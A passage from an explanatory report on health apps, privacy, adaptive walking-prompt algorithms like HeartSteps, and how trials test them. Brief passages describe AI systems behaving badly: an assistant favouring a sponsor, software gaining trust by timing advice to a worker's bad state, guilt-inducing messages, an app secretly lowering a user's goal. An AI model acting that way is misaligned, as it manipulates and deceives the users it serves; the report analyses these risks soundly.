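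Google is paying $48 million and Flo $8 million to settle privacy claims on behalf of roughly 12 million users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026). Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that the judge said in October 2026 he would give the settlements final approval. If every user had claimed, each would have received about $5 before legal fees. Those who did claim will probably get more, but the money will arrive at least seven years after their data left their phones.

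Penalties can be much larger when a court counts each violation. In October 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users* (Compton, 2026). That case did not concern health data, and Meta plans to appeal. Such sums may deter other companies, but no privacy setting would have protected a Flo user in 2017, because she could not see the transfer.

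### What would make people share?

People seem willing to share health data if they get something useful in return. *Behavioural perspectives on personal health data sharing and app design* (Li, Yarime and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2023 survey in Hong Kong and London about an imaginary app that gave personalised advice on respiratory health. More than 60% of the 1,308 respondents analysed in Hong Kong and 75% of the 1,014 in London were willing to share data for personalised advice.

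Control over data mattered more in London than in Hong Kong. Londoners who said they would share data if they could control its use were also more willing to use the app. In Hong Kong that link was not statistically significant, and trust in the organisations involved mattered more. About 60% of Londoners were willing to share data with a government health agency, while about 60% of people in Hong Kong were unwilling. In written comments, some people in Hong Kong doubted that companies or government departments would be punished for leaking data. People with that worry have little reason to value a privacy setting, because they may not believe anyone will respect it.

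The comparison between the cities is rough because the two groups may have differed in more than where they lived. Londoners came from a website that pays people to take surveys, while people in Hong Kong answered an email from a polling institute. People may also behave differently with a real app. One of the researchers has worked as a consultant for Flo.

Goodman (2025), in *Trust and Perceived Trustworthiness in Health-Related Data Sharing Among UK Adults*, asked 1,192 people in July 2022 whom they trusted with their health data. About 80% said they could usually or almost always trust their family, 77% the National Health Service and 45% technology companies. The reasons they chose most often were familiarity for family, responsible behaviour for the health service, and responsible behaviour and openness for technology companies.

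Those are sensible reasons, but users can rarely check whether a company has either quality. A clear privacy notice makes a company look open, and Flo had given its users reassuring statements about confidentiality.

People who trusted all three groups more were less likely to have used a health tracker. Goodman suggests that people who trust the health service may feel less need to monitor themselves, while some keen self-trackers may distrust institutions. But people who trusted technology companies more were more willing to use such devices.

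### Keeping data closer to the user

A watch can choose its 5 p.m. reminder without sending anyone the 58-year-old's step data. The company installs a trained model on the watch, and her readings and the model's output stay there. To improve the model, each watch can train it on its own data and send back only the changes to the model, which the company averages across many users. Individual changes can still reveal information about a user's data, so careful designs combine them before the company sees them or add random noise.

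Noise can protect individuals while still revealing the overall pattern. Suppose an app wants to know how many users felt low this week. Each phone secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it tosses again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. If a share p of users felt low, the share of "yes" answers will be

p/2 + 1/4

If 30% of the answers are "yes", then about 10% of users felt low. But only a quarter of the users whose phones sent "yes" felt low, so the company can't tell much about any one of them. The answers are useful for research, but not for advising the 58-year-old about her own heart rate. The large models behind chatbots also mostly run in data centres, so her question usually has to leave her phone.

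A provider can also collect less. The watch could send ChatGPT a daily average instead of every reading, which would hide when she woke up or got upset. In Google's test, short summaries of medical records worked about as well as full notes, so less data doesn't always mean worse advice. But withholding one kind of data may hide less than she expects. The model that Narayanswamy and colleagues built can estimate missing sensor readings from the others, and its larger versions improved less when given demographic facts, perhaps because they had already inferred them from the sensor data.

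A *personal data store* is a digital space where a user keeps her data and decides who can read it. She might let a sleep app see last month's heart rates but not her medical records, and end its access later. *Personal data store ecosystems in health and social care* (2024), by researchers at the University of Southampton, lists several such projects, including BBC Box and Solid, but says few people use them. Managing a store takes work, and having everything in one place could make it easier to share too much. Her data also reveal things about others. If she drives her mother to hospital every Tuesday, her location history partly records her mother's health.

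Ending an app's access doesn't remove the data it has already copied. Deletion can also be incomplete, because a company might erase a reading but keep what it inferred from it, or someone else might still have a copy. Some products don't offer even basic deletion, as Bhatia found with the memory of Google's health coach.

### Is control enough?

Using these controls properly would take a lot of time. A user with 20 services that each change their terms twice a year would spend ten hours a year on the changes if each took 15 minutes to understand. Most people understandably don't read privacy notices, and *Personal data store ecosystems in health and social care* reports that people have made little use of their right to move data between services. Privacy may not be their priority either. In a small reader poll accompanying Bhatia's article, 71% of 126 votes for the most important feature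 of a health app went to accurate insights and 7% to privacy controls.

Users' individual choices also can't control what a company learns from other people's data. If thousands of pregnant women share their watch data, a company can learn to recognise pregnancy in a woman who has never mentioned it. *Asking the Right Questions* (Haupt, 2024) discusses law professor Ignacio Cofone's argument that treating privacy as a series of contracts overlooks this wider system and the power within it.

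Even perfect privacy would not stop a system with a bad objective from harming users. A feed could run entirely on the 58-year-old's phone, never share what she watches, and still learn to show her stroke videos at 11 p.m. The hospital software treated Black patients unfairly because it predicted cost instead of need, not because it leaked anyone's records.

Control over personal data can make it easier for users to switch providers, as well as keeping their information private. If a user can take two years of health readings to a rival, her current provider has more reason to treat her well. This only helps if a better rival exists and she can tell that she is getting bad advice.

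Users' control over their data can also help outsiders find out what a system does on users' behalf. The Mozilla Foundation could test YouTube's buttons because thousands of volunteers shared their data. In the Flo case, the users' expert, Serge Egelman, ran old versions of the app and recorded what they sent to Meta. He also examined source code that Flo had handed over for the case, which an ordinary user could not have obtained.

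But privacy and outside checks can conflict. Researchers could detect the hospital software's racial bias only because they had detailed records that included patients' race. If the hospital had collected less data, the software would have been just as unfair, and the bias would have been much harder to detect. Processing data on the device causes the same problem, because auditors can't examine records stored only on people's watches. If a watch stores all its data locally, its wearer needs a way to export her readings and the reminders it gave her, so that she can share them with someone who knows how to check them.

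## How can a system be built to pursue the user's own goals?

A walking app comes closer to pursuing its user's goals if it accounts for the later downsides of each prompt, finds out what the user wants, and stays within certain limits regardless of its forecasts. Researchers have designed ways to do all of this, but have tested most of them only on simulated users. In a large trial with real users, software that learned which prompts to send added about 210 steps a day after two months, but by then it was not clearly better than choosing prompts at random.

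### The parts of a walking programme

A programme that adapts to its user needs times when it may act, data to consult, prompts to choose from, a short-term result to learn from and a long-term goal. HeartSteps, a walking app from American university researchers, is one example. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the app's second version, built for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure.

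If the 58-year-old joined, she would choose five times of day about two and a half hours apart, such as lunchtime and after dinner. At each decision point, the app either sends a suggestion that suits her situation or sends nothing. It uses her location, the temperature, her steps in the last half hour and on the previous day, how much her activity at that time has varied over the past week, and how much she uses the app. If the sensors suggest that she is driving, the app always sends nothing.

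The proximal outcome is her step count over the next 30 minutes. The software uses the logarithm of that count, so an increase from 100 to 200 steps matters as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The distal goal is for her to become more active and stay that way, which should help her blood pressure.

A proximal outcome, such as whether someone opens an app, can become a poor measure of benefit once a programme succeeds. LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, uses an app that can send a reminder when they arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. Its algorithm learns from whether they open the app in the next half hour. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, point out that someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need to open it. The algorithm would then treat the reminders as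 ineffective and send fewer, even though her diet had improved. The team accepted this because fewer messages also meant less burden on participants. A company that made money from app opens might have tried harder to get her to open the app again.

### Making a prompt pay for its later cost

People tend to respond less to prompts as they receive more of them. In data from the first HeartSteps trial, suggestions had a smaller effect on people who had recently received many, and these people also walked less afterwards. A bandit algorithm that optimizes only for the next half hour doesn't account for these effects, so it sends too many suggestions.

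Liao and colleagues therefore gave the software a running count of recent prompts, called the *dosage*. At each decision point, it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the last one. A prompt still has half its original weight more than two and a half days later. The software then sends a suggestion with probability

P(send) = Pr( f(s)ᵀβ > η(x) ), where β ~ N(μ, Σ)

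Here s is the user's situation, and f(s) lists a few of its features, such as her location. β is the effect of each feature on how well a suggestion works, so f(s)ᵀβ is the extra walking that a suggestion would produce in the next half hour. The software keeps a best estimate of β, μ, and a measure of its uncertainty, Σ, and updates both every night. In effect, it draws one plausible value for the extra walking and sends the suggestion if that value is greater than the charge, η(x). This method is called *Thompson sampling*. When the uncertainty is large, the draws vary widely, so the software sometimes sends a suggestion and sometimes doesn't, and it learns from the results.

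The charge is the future walking that a prompt would cost her at dosage x:

η(x) = γ × [H(x, silent) − H(x, send)]

H is the total reward expected from later decision points, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

Suppose the 58-year-old has used the app for two months. At first the software expected a 5 p.m. suggestion to add 350 steps, but it now expects 120, with a standard deviation of 150. Suppose also that each unit of dosage costs her 30 steps at every later decision point. (These figures are invented, and they use plain steps instead of logarithms.) A prompt now adds 1 to the dosage at the next decision point, 0.95 at the one after, and so on. If γ is 0.9, the later cost is

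0.9 × 30 + 0.9² × 28.5 + 0.9³ × 27.1 + … ≈ 186 steps

Sending a prompt is the best choice for the next half hour, because it should add 120 steps. But it reduces later steps by 186, so not sending one is better overall by 66 steps. The table adds two other moments with the same uncertainty and the same later reduction.

| Moment | Expected gain now | Gain minus later cost | Chance of sending, ignoring later cost | Chance of sending, counting it |
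|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m. on a workday | 120 | −66 | 79% | 33% |
| Saturday morning near a park | 300 | +114 | 80% | 78% |
| 9 p.m. after a long day | 15 | −171 | 54% | 13% |

The charge hardly affects the Saturday prompt but removes most of the evening prompts. HeartSteps limits the chance of sending a prompt to between 10% and 80%, so that the software keeps learning and researchers can analyse the data afterwards. Without the 80% cap, the first figure for Saturday would be 98%.

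The algorithm still gives little weight to the distant future. In simulations, a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 worked best. With five decision points a day, this means that steps taken a day later count 59% as much as steps taken now, and steps taken a week later count 2.5% as much. The charge protects her responsiveness over the next few days, but the algorithm does not take into account her blood pressure next year.

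### From simulation to real users

Liao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users based on the 37 people in the first trial. It earned more reward than a standard bandit for 29 of the 37. But the simulation used the same dosage rule as the algorithm, which probably improved its results.

In the pilot with real people, the eight participants took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision point than in their first week, when they wore a tracker but received no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved. Because the pilot had no control group, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the suggestions and how much from having a new app with several other features.

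In the pilot, one participant walked slightly less than before, and the software's estimate of the benefit fell below zero, yet it kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. Another participant responded strongly at first. That response began to fade around 10 July, but the software did not really start to cut back until 16 July. The researchers concluded that the charge reacted too slowly and began revising it.

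In a much larger trial in Google's Fitbit app in 2024, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 users to no extra nudges, random nudges, nudges from fixed rules, or nudges chosen by a bandit algorithm. The analysis covered 7,711 of them. After a month, the bandit group was walking 296 more steps a day than the group without extra nudges and 218 more than the random group. After two months, it was walking 210 more steps a day than the group without extra nudges, and its differences from the random and fixed-rule groups were no longer statistically significant.

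The bandit could choose among six message themes, such as planning or social support, and between morning and afternoon. It could not skip a message, because everyone in the three nudged groups received one a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether an app would do better by sending nothing on some days. A review of similar programmes, *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, pooled four randomised trials and found an average gain of 534 steps a day, but the true average could be anywhere from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147.

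### Modelling how a user responds over time

HeartSteps uses a single dosage for all its messages. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) instead model each kind of message as losing its effect with use and regaining it after a break. An app could pause its suggestions of after-dinner walks for a week while still suggesting the stairs at work. The method did better than existing algorithms on data from two past trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder. The researchers have not yet used it to choose messages for real people, whose responsiveness may recover more slowly than the model assumes.

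What a user does with a suggestion also affects how she responds to the next one. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model her capacity to engage as

x(tomorrow) = a·x(today) + b·(app asks) + c·(she does it) + noise

The higher the user's capacity, x, the more likely she is to follow a suggestion. Suppose that each suggestion lowers x by 0.3 and completing the task raises it by 0.5. The app can suggest a 4,000-step walk, which she has a 50% chance of taking, or a 1,000-step walk, which she has an 80% chance of taking. Suggesting the long walk produces 2,000 steps on average, compared with 800 for the short one. But it also lowers her capacity by 0.05 on average, while suggesting the short walk raises it by 0.1. An app designed to keep her walking into the spring might start with the short one.

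Pulick and colleagues tested their planning algorithm on synthetic patients, using data from a trial about sitting at work. In the worst cases, its shortfall from the ideal plan was a third to a half of the next-best method's. For some types of patient, simpler methods worked well enough.

Other researchers want to replace the next half hour's steps with an outcome closer to the final goal. This is difficult because a programme makes hundreds of decisions but produces only one final result. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, give the example of a ten-day trial for people quitting smoking, with up to six decisions a day. If each of the 60 decisions were a coin toss, the chance that a participant received any particular sequence would be about one in a billion billion, so researchers can't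 just compare people who received different sequences. Wolf and colleagues instead compare rules that set the probability of a prompt in each situation, and keep those rules close to what the trial did at the early decision points. Researchers can apply this method to a finished trial, and the results could guide the next version of an app.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm for a forthcoming trial called ADAPT. The algorithm will try to improve how participants say they feel about being active, because people who enjoy exercise tend to keep it up. It will make 12 decisions a week and receive at most one score. In its model, a suggestion can make activity more appealing, but it can also annoy the user, make the app seem less useful and lower her score a week later. The team has compared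 versions of the algorithm in a simulator, and plans to begin the 36-week trial with 75 people in fall 2026.

In *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions*, Lin, Miao and colleagues (2026) target health directly. They use months of step counts and repeated health measurements from an American research programme to work out which pattern of daily steps goes with the lowest risk of heart and metabolic disease for a given person. Because participants were not assigned their step patterns, those whose patterns go with lower risk may be healthier for other reasons.

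A system can also model how much the user trusts it. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) simulates software that tells construction workers when to rest or drink water, with no real workers taking part. The more a simulated worker trusts the software, the more likely they are to comply. For workers whose trust changed easily, software that planned two steps ahead avoided making recommendations, while software that planned further ahead gradually built trust.

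### Finding out what the user wants

Better planning helps the 58-year-old only if the software plans for something she wants, and the obvious way to find out what she wants is to ask her.

The Fitbit trial tested a version of this, using fixed rules based on a survey that each person filled in at the start. Someone who reported trouble with planning received more messages about planning, and someone who preferred mornings received 70% of their messages in the morning. This group did not do significantly better than the group that received random messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that answers from a single day can't reflect circumstances that change from day to day. People may also misjudge what stops them from exercising. None of the answers could change the goal, because the bandit optimized step counts for everyone. A more useful question would ask about a trade-off, such as whether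 people would rather walk another 1,000 steps a day or have their evenings undisturbed.

Asking users questions more often gives more current answers but interrupts them more. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) describes an algorithm that decides each day whether a survey is worth the annoyance. In simulations based on 42 HeartSteps participants, it did worse at first than never asking, then improved faster as it learned how large the surveys' negative effects were.

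An app could also ask her to rate its advice afterwards, as chatbots do, but people can prefer advice that serves them badly. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural India four chatbots that gave the same health advice in different voices. The workers most liked the one that told stories about other health workers, and they often trusted it even when its advice was wrong. They least liked the one that spoke formally for the health department, but they were better at resisting its mistakes. A developer who picked the highest-rated version would therefore have picked the one that encouraged the most misplaced trust. Ratings also leave out people who deleted the app because it annoyed them.

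Free text lets users mention things that forms don't cover. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) describes a system in which a bandit algorithm selects a message and a language model can block it based on what the user last wrote. For example, the app sends nothing if the user has written that she twisted her ankle. The largest of the three models tested made the right decision 99.9% of the time, and the two smaller ones 88% and 92%. The smaller models mostly erred by blocking messages they should have allowed, which is the safer kind of mistake here.

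These figures come from a simulation in which ChatGPT wrote the users' descriptions, so the descriptions were probably clearer than what real people would write. "Knee a bit stiff, might loosen up" is harder to interpret than a report of a twisted ankle. The examples of people who couldn't walk also included "I do not want to walk" and "I can't find my shoes". Some people may have joined the programme to overcome that kind of reluctance, and an app that gave way to it every time would not help them. Karine and Marlin warn that people may be least likely to reply when something serious has happened.

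Each method fails in a different way, so an app could use them to check each other. The 58-year-old could set her goal by answering a question about trade-offs and report exceptions in free text. The app could then ask her another question only when her ratings or behaviour no longer fit the goal.

### Limits that forecasts can't override

Suppose she tells the app not to suggest walks while her knee hurts. A developer could implement this as a penalty of 100 steps on the value of any suggestion on those days. On most days, this penalty would stop the app from suggesting a walk. But on a Saturday morning near the park, a suggestion is worth 114 steps even after accounting for its later drawbacks, so the app would still make it.

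Forecast errors make this worse. The suggestions that overcome the penalty will often be those whose benefit the software has overestimated, just as the patients at the top of a hospital's list are often those whose need was overestimated. HeartSteps also has a minimum 10% chance of sending a prompt at each of its five daily decision points, so even with an enormous penalty, a user with a bad knee would still get about one prompt every two days.

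A constraint removes an option before the software compares any forecasts. HeartSteps handles driving this way, and ADAPT lets participants temporarily switch suggestions off, so the algorithm can only choose to send nothing. Karine and Marlin's veto also works outside the reward. Penalties are still suitable for preferences the user would happily trade, such as liking mornings better than evenings.

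With a penalty, it also matters who sets the exchange rate. The construction software minimises

λ × (health loss) + (1 − λ) × (lost work)

Suppose a rest break would prevent 2 units of health loss but lose 1 unit of work. If λ is 0.5, the health benefit counts as 1 and the lost work as 0.5, so the software recommends the break. If λ is 0.2, the benefit counts as 0.4 and the lost work as 0.8, so the software doesn't recommend a break to an equally overheated worker. An employer running the software could choose λ, and the workers might never learn its value. A constraint could require a warning above a certain level of heat strain, whatever value the employer chose.

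Constraints work only if the software can tell when they apply. A watch can't detect a sore knee, so the user needs a button to signal that a constraint applies, without having to explain why. Outsiders also need to know which limits exist. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that developers report the probability of sending a prompt, the conditions that rule one out and the limits on burden as part of the system's policy, rather than as technical details.

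### An agent on the user's side

In all of these designs, the provider still chooses the reward. Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, propose giving each person a software agent that would learn their preferences and deal with companies and public services for them. The agent would have access to the person's data, which would stay on their device or with a trusted third party. Companies and services would receive only the information each transaction needed.

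For instance, the 58-year-old's agent might approach her insurer for her, so that she wouldn't have to read the terms or argue with anyone. The insurer wants evidence that she is active, but it doesn't need her heart rate or location. The agent could ask for a target based on her usual 4,000 steps instead of the standard 8,000, confirm each day only that she had met it, and request a pause when her knee hurt.

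The idea of an agent that pursues its user's goals predates today's chatbots. *AAPPeC* (2015), for example, describes one that bargains with online companies over what a consumer should get in return for personal data. One long-standing obstacle, according to *Fetch.ai* (2025), is that people find it hard to convey complicated preferences to software. In *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models*, Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah (2025) argue that language models could help, since users can explain what they want in ordinary words and correct the agent when it gets their preferences wrong.

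Negotiation also requires the insurer to take part, and it has little reason to rewrite its scheme for one customer's agent, though it might if 100,000 customers' agents asked for the same change. It might also worry that an agent would understate a customer's fitness to get an easier target. Koohy, Buermann and colleagues write in *Adaptive incentive engineering in citizen-centric AI* (2024) that incentives which adjust to people and circumstances have been used very little in practice, and that researchers still need to evaluate them by their real-world results.

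A larger difficulty is that whoever builds the agent may have interests that conflict with the user's. OpenAI's dots already do a little of this work, for example when they request a refund from a shop. But OpenAI also sells advertising, and the flight-booking experiments showed that an assistant will readily favour a sponsor when its instructions encourage it to. An agent that earned commission from insurers would have the original conflict of interest again. Still, the user would have one agent to check instead of dozens of providers, and could pay for the agent herself.

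### Does planning ahead encourage manipulation?

Software that plans further ahead has more to gain from changing its user, as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories showed. Recommending longer planning as a way to serve the user may therefore seem inconsistent.

How to build a system that pursues the user's own goals depends on which effects the software can plan for. In the HeartSteps planning model, a prompt affects later days only through the dosage, a measure of how many prompts the user has recently received. When prompts wear people out, planning further ahead makes the software send fewer of them. The software can't predict that an anxious user would walk more next month, because the model doesn't include anxiety.

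Models that include engagement or trust give the software more to exploit. In the construction simulation, a worker's trust rises when a recommendation comes while they are in a bad state and falls when it comes while they are fairly well, so the software can sometimes gain trust by waiting until the worker feels worse. The health term in the software's objective discourages this, but how strongly depends on λ.

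Developers can reduce the danger by having the software weigh burden and health over long periods, without rewarding it for changing what a user wants unless she has agreed to that change. ADAPT tries to make people like exercise more. This changes what they want, but people who join an exercise trial would presumably welcome it. Restricting the software to a fixed set of prewritten messages also helps. An algorithm that learns by trial and error can come to favour messages that induce guilt, even if its model has no variable for guilt, but only if someone has written such messages. A chatbot that composes its own messages doesn't have this protection.

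### When the user's goal is unsafe

Following a user's stated goal exactly can hurt her. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for 25,000 steps a day and tell the app to ignore any complaints. The 58-year-old might set a hard training plan in January and report chest pain in March, and software that treated the plan as final would keep urging her to train.

Some limits therefore have to come from outside the user. If the user reports chest pain, for example, the app should stop suggesting exercise and tell her to get medical help, whatever her goal is. Stein and Yazdanpanah similarly let users decide how a system behaves only within what the law allows.

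A provider might call anything it dislikes unsafe. One protection is to let safety limits stop the app from encouraging something, but not let them secretly replace a user's goal. If the app declines to coach someone towards 25,000 steps and explains why, she can still walk them or show the explanation to her doctor. She has no chance to object if the app instead lowers her target to 8,000 without telling her and praises her for reaching it.

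A user's stated goals can also conflict, as when the 58-year-old limits stroke videos at the weekend and wants them back at 11 p.m. She could decide in advance that any request to stop a prompt takes effect at once, while a request to lift a limit she set herself waits until morning.

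## How can anyone check whether a system serves its users?

Checking a system takes several tests, because each misses failures that another would catch. Randomised trials can show whether a system changes what people do and whether the change lasts, though many published trials are too small to detect the modest gains these systems tend to produce. Surveys can show whether people are glad of the change, and paired tests can show whether a payer's money alters the advice. A provider could run all of these tests on its own product, but outsiders can run only some of them.

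### What past records can show

A hospital that wants software to recommend blood pressure drugs can test it cheaply on past patients' records, by working out what the software would have recommended for each patient and estimating how they would have fared. This kind of test is only the third of six rungs in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Yunfan Zhao's September 2026 review of medical software that learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions.

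| Rung | Question | For the blood pressure software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the software's task match the real decision? | Doctors and patients agree on what counts as success |
| 2. Identification | Can the records support a fair comparison? | Analysts check why similar patients got different drugs |
| 3. Estimation | Would its choices have led to better results? | Analysts compare them with the doctors' choices, using several methods |
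| 4. Stress testing | Does the answer survive plausible changes? | They repeat the analysis for other hospitals, groups and definitions of success |
| 5. Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | The software runs silently, then in a controlled trial |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Staff track results and withdraw the software if they worsen |

Passing a more advanced check can't make up for failing a basic one. The American software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs failed the most basic check, however accurate its predictions were.

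Software can also score well on the third rung and still make care worse. Suppose a strong drug reduces hospital admissions for everyone, but doctors give it mostly to frail patients, and the records don't say who is frail.

| Patients | Admitted with the drug | Admitted without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 frail patients | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 100 robust patients | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
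| Both groups, as the records show them | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The software is given only the bottom row, so it learns never to recommend the drug. If the hospital followed this advice, the admission rate would rise from 20.5% under the doctors to 25%, although the rate predicted from the records is 16%. A million more records of the same kind would reduce the software's statistical uncertainty without correcting the mistake.

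When treatment involves many decisions, records also include too few patients whose treatment matched the software's recommendations throughout. If doctors made the software's choice half the time, only about ten patients in 10,000 would match through ten decisions in a row. And records don't show how doctors will react to the software, which they may ignore or trust too much.

Zhao finds that most studies of treatment use only past records. Studies of health apps are more often randomised, but they usually measure a short-term response. The review is selective and has a single author, so it doesn't establish how common each weakness is. Its most practical proposal is that every study should state the highest level of evidence it has reached.

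### Does the prompt work?

A micro-randomised trial is one way to reach the fifth rung. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) describes an example, the first trial of the walking app HeartSteps, which preceded the app's learning version and followed 44 adults for six weeks. Five times a day, at moments each person had chosen, the app randomly suggested a short walk (30% probability), suggested standing up or stretching (30%), or sent nothing (40%).

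The 37 people who completed the trial had 7,770 of these decision points in total, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018). The app made somewhat fewer random choices than that, because it always sent nothing when someone seemed to be driving or was already walking.

The trial estimates

effect = average of [Y(send) − Y(silent)]

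where Y(send) is the number of steps a person would take in the next 30 minutes after a suggestion, and Y(silent) is the number without one. Nobody can observe both at the same moment. But because chance decided which moments got a suggestion, the two sets of moments should be alike on average in weather, mood and everything else. Each person serves as her own comparison, so a few dozen people can be enough.

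On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people took without one, a 14% increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions added 59 steps, while suggestions to stand or stretch had no detectable effect.

The effect also faded fast. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, put it at 66% on the first day and 16% midway through the trial. The straight line they fitted reaches zero around day 29. By contrast, one scenario in *MRT-SS Calculator* (2016), which describes a tool for planning such trials and uses HeartSteps as an example, had the effect starting at zero and peaking around day 28. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a trial with 93 students, messages likewise raised daily steps at first.

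The data can also improve the test. Yu and Qian (2024) analyzed the HeartSteps data minute by minute in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*. They found that people began to respond about ten minutes after a suggestion and stopped after about forty, so the 30-minute window missed the end of the response. People responded more on weekdays and when they had been sitting.

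These results hold only for the schedule on which the suggestions were sent. Qian and colleagues point out that the same suggestion might have no effect on someone who already gets four a day, but a larger effect on someone who gets one every other day.

### Does the gain last, and does it improve health?

Three suggestions a day at 35 steps each come to about 105 steps, or a minute's walk, which may be too little to affect anyone's heart. Qian and colleagues add that people who walk after a prompt may walk less later in the day, and that the theory linking the short-term response to health may be wrong. A micro-randomised trial can't settle these questions because everyone in it gets prompts. Measuring the effects of months of prompting requires a comparison group that gets none.

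In the VALENTINE trial, Golbus, Gupta and colleagues gave smartwatches to 220 American patients recovering from heart problems and randomly assigned about half of them to also receive an app and text messages (*A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation*, 2023). For that half, the software also decided at random whether to send each activity message. Atluri, Gupta and colleagues analysed 70,552 of these decisions among 108 people (*Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, 2026). In the first month, a message raised steps over the next hour by 17% for people with Fitbits and by 10% for people with Apple Watches, though the Apple Watch result was not quite statistically significant.

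Yet after six months, Golbus and colleagues found no significant benefit. Compared with the control group, the change in how far patients could walk in six minutes was 31 metres better among Apple Watch users and 7 metres worse among Fitbit users. The change in daily steps was 69 steps better among Apple Watch users and 958 steps worse among Fitbit users. Chance could explain all of these differences.

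If the team had run only the micro-randomised part, the messages would have looked modestly successful. The comparison with the control group was less favourable, but inconclusive. Among Apple Watch users, the true effect on daily steps could have been anywhere from a loss of 879 to a gain of 1,017. The trial also can't show whether the watches helped, because every participant got one.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the control group. The algorithm in the LowSalt4Life 2 trial learns from whether people open the app, but the trial measures how much salt people eat, comparing the app plus reminders with the app alone. Gonzalez and colleagues also plan to check afterwards whether opening the app was a suitable stand-in for choosing low-salt food. A commercial provider could run the same check on whatever its own algorithm is rewarded for.

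A video company could keep a similar group by randomly choosing 1% of its users and showing them only the newest posts from accounts they follow, for a year. A comparison that long might catch a slowly growing taste for alarming videos that a week's test would miss. The company would have to include people who quit in the comparison, because if the regular feed drove away everyone it upset, a survey of the remaining users would be misleadingly positive. Friends in different groups would also send each other videos, which would make the regular feed's effect look smaller than it is.

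Withholding suggestions to measure their effect isn't always fair. If reminders clearly help people take their blood pressure pills, nobody should go without them for a year for the sake of a study. A provider launching a new feature could instead switch it on for different users at random dates and compare the early users with those still waiting.

### How many people does it take?

Suppose a walking app really adds 180 steps a day, about the headline gain for NudgeRank. To detect that gain, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

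n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

people in each group. Here δ is the gain, and σ is the standard deviation of daily steps between people. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the gain. In VALENTINE, the standard deviations at the start were 3,190 steps in one group and 3,665 in the other, so 3,500 is a reasonable assumption. Then

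n = 2 × 7.84 × 3,500² ÷ 180² ≈ 5,900

and the trial needs nearly 12,000 people. Researchers can reduce that by measuring everyone's steps beforehand. If the earlier and later counts have a correlation of 0.7, about 3,000 people per group will do.

With 110 people per group, about the size of VALENTINE, a simple comparison would have only a 7% chance of detecting the gain. Most trials of that size would therefore miss it and suggest that the app doesn't work. Any that did detect it would overstate it, because a difference would have to exceed about 900 steps, five times the true gain, to be significant.

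The Google trial in the Fitbit app, with 7,711 people in four groups, came much closer to the necessary size. But a large sample doesn't make a doubtful comparison, such as NudgeRank's, reliable.

### Who gains and who loses?

An average gain of 180 steps could mean that 95 people in 100 walk 200 steps more while the other five walk 200 fewer because their knees hurt. Breaking the results down by group might reveal this, but the trial would need four times as many participants, or nearly 48,000, to detect a 180-step difference between the gains of two equally large groups, such as men and women.

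Small trials that search for such differences tend to find some by chance. Atluri and colleagues made 64 comparisons across two kinds of watch and two periods, looking for people who responded more or messages that worked better. Five were significant, and chance alone would have produced about three. In the first month, people under 65 responded more than older people if they had Apple Watches, but not if they had Fitbits. The most striking result was that patients who had had valve surgery responded especially well, but it came from seven people with Fitbits and did not appear in the Apple Watch data. Atluri and colleagues rightly concluded that no characteristic consistently mattered.

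A provider should choose a few important groups to compare, such as people with injuries or on low incomes, before it sees the data. It should also report how uncertain each result is. A small trial that finds no difference between groups hasn't shown that the system treats them equally.

### Are users glad they did it?

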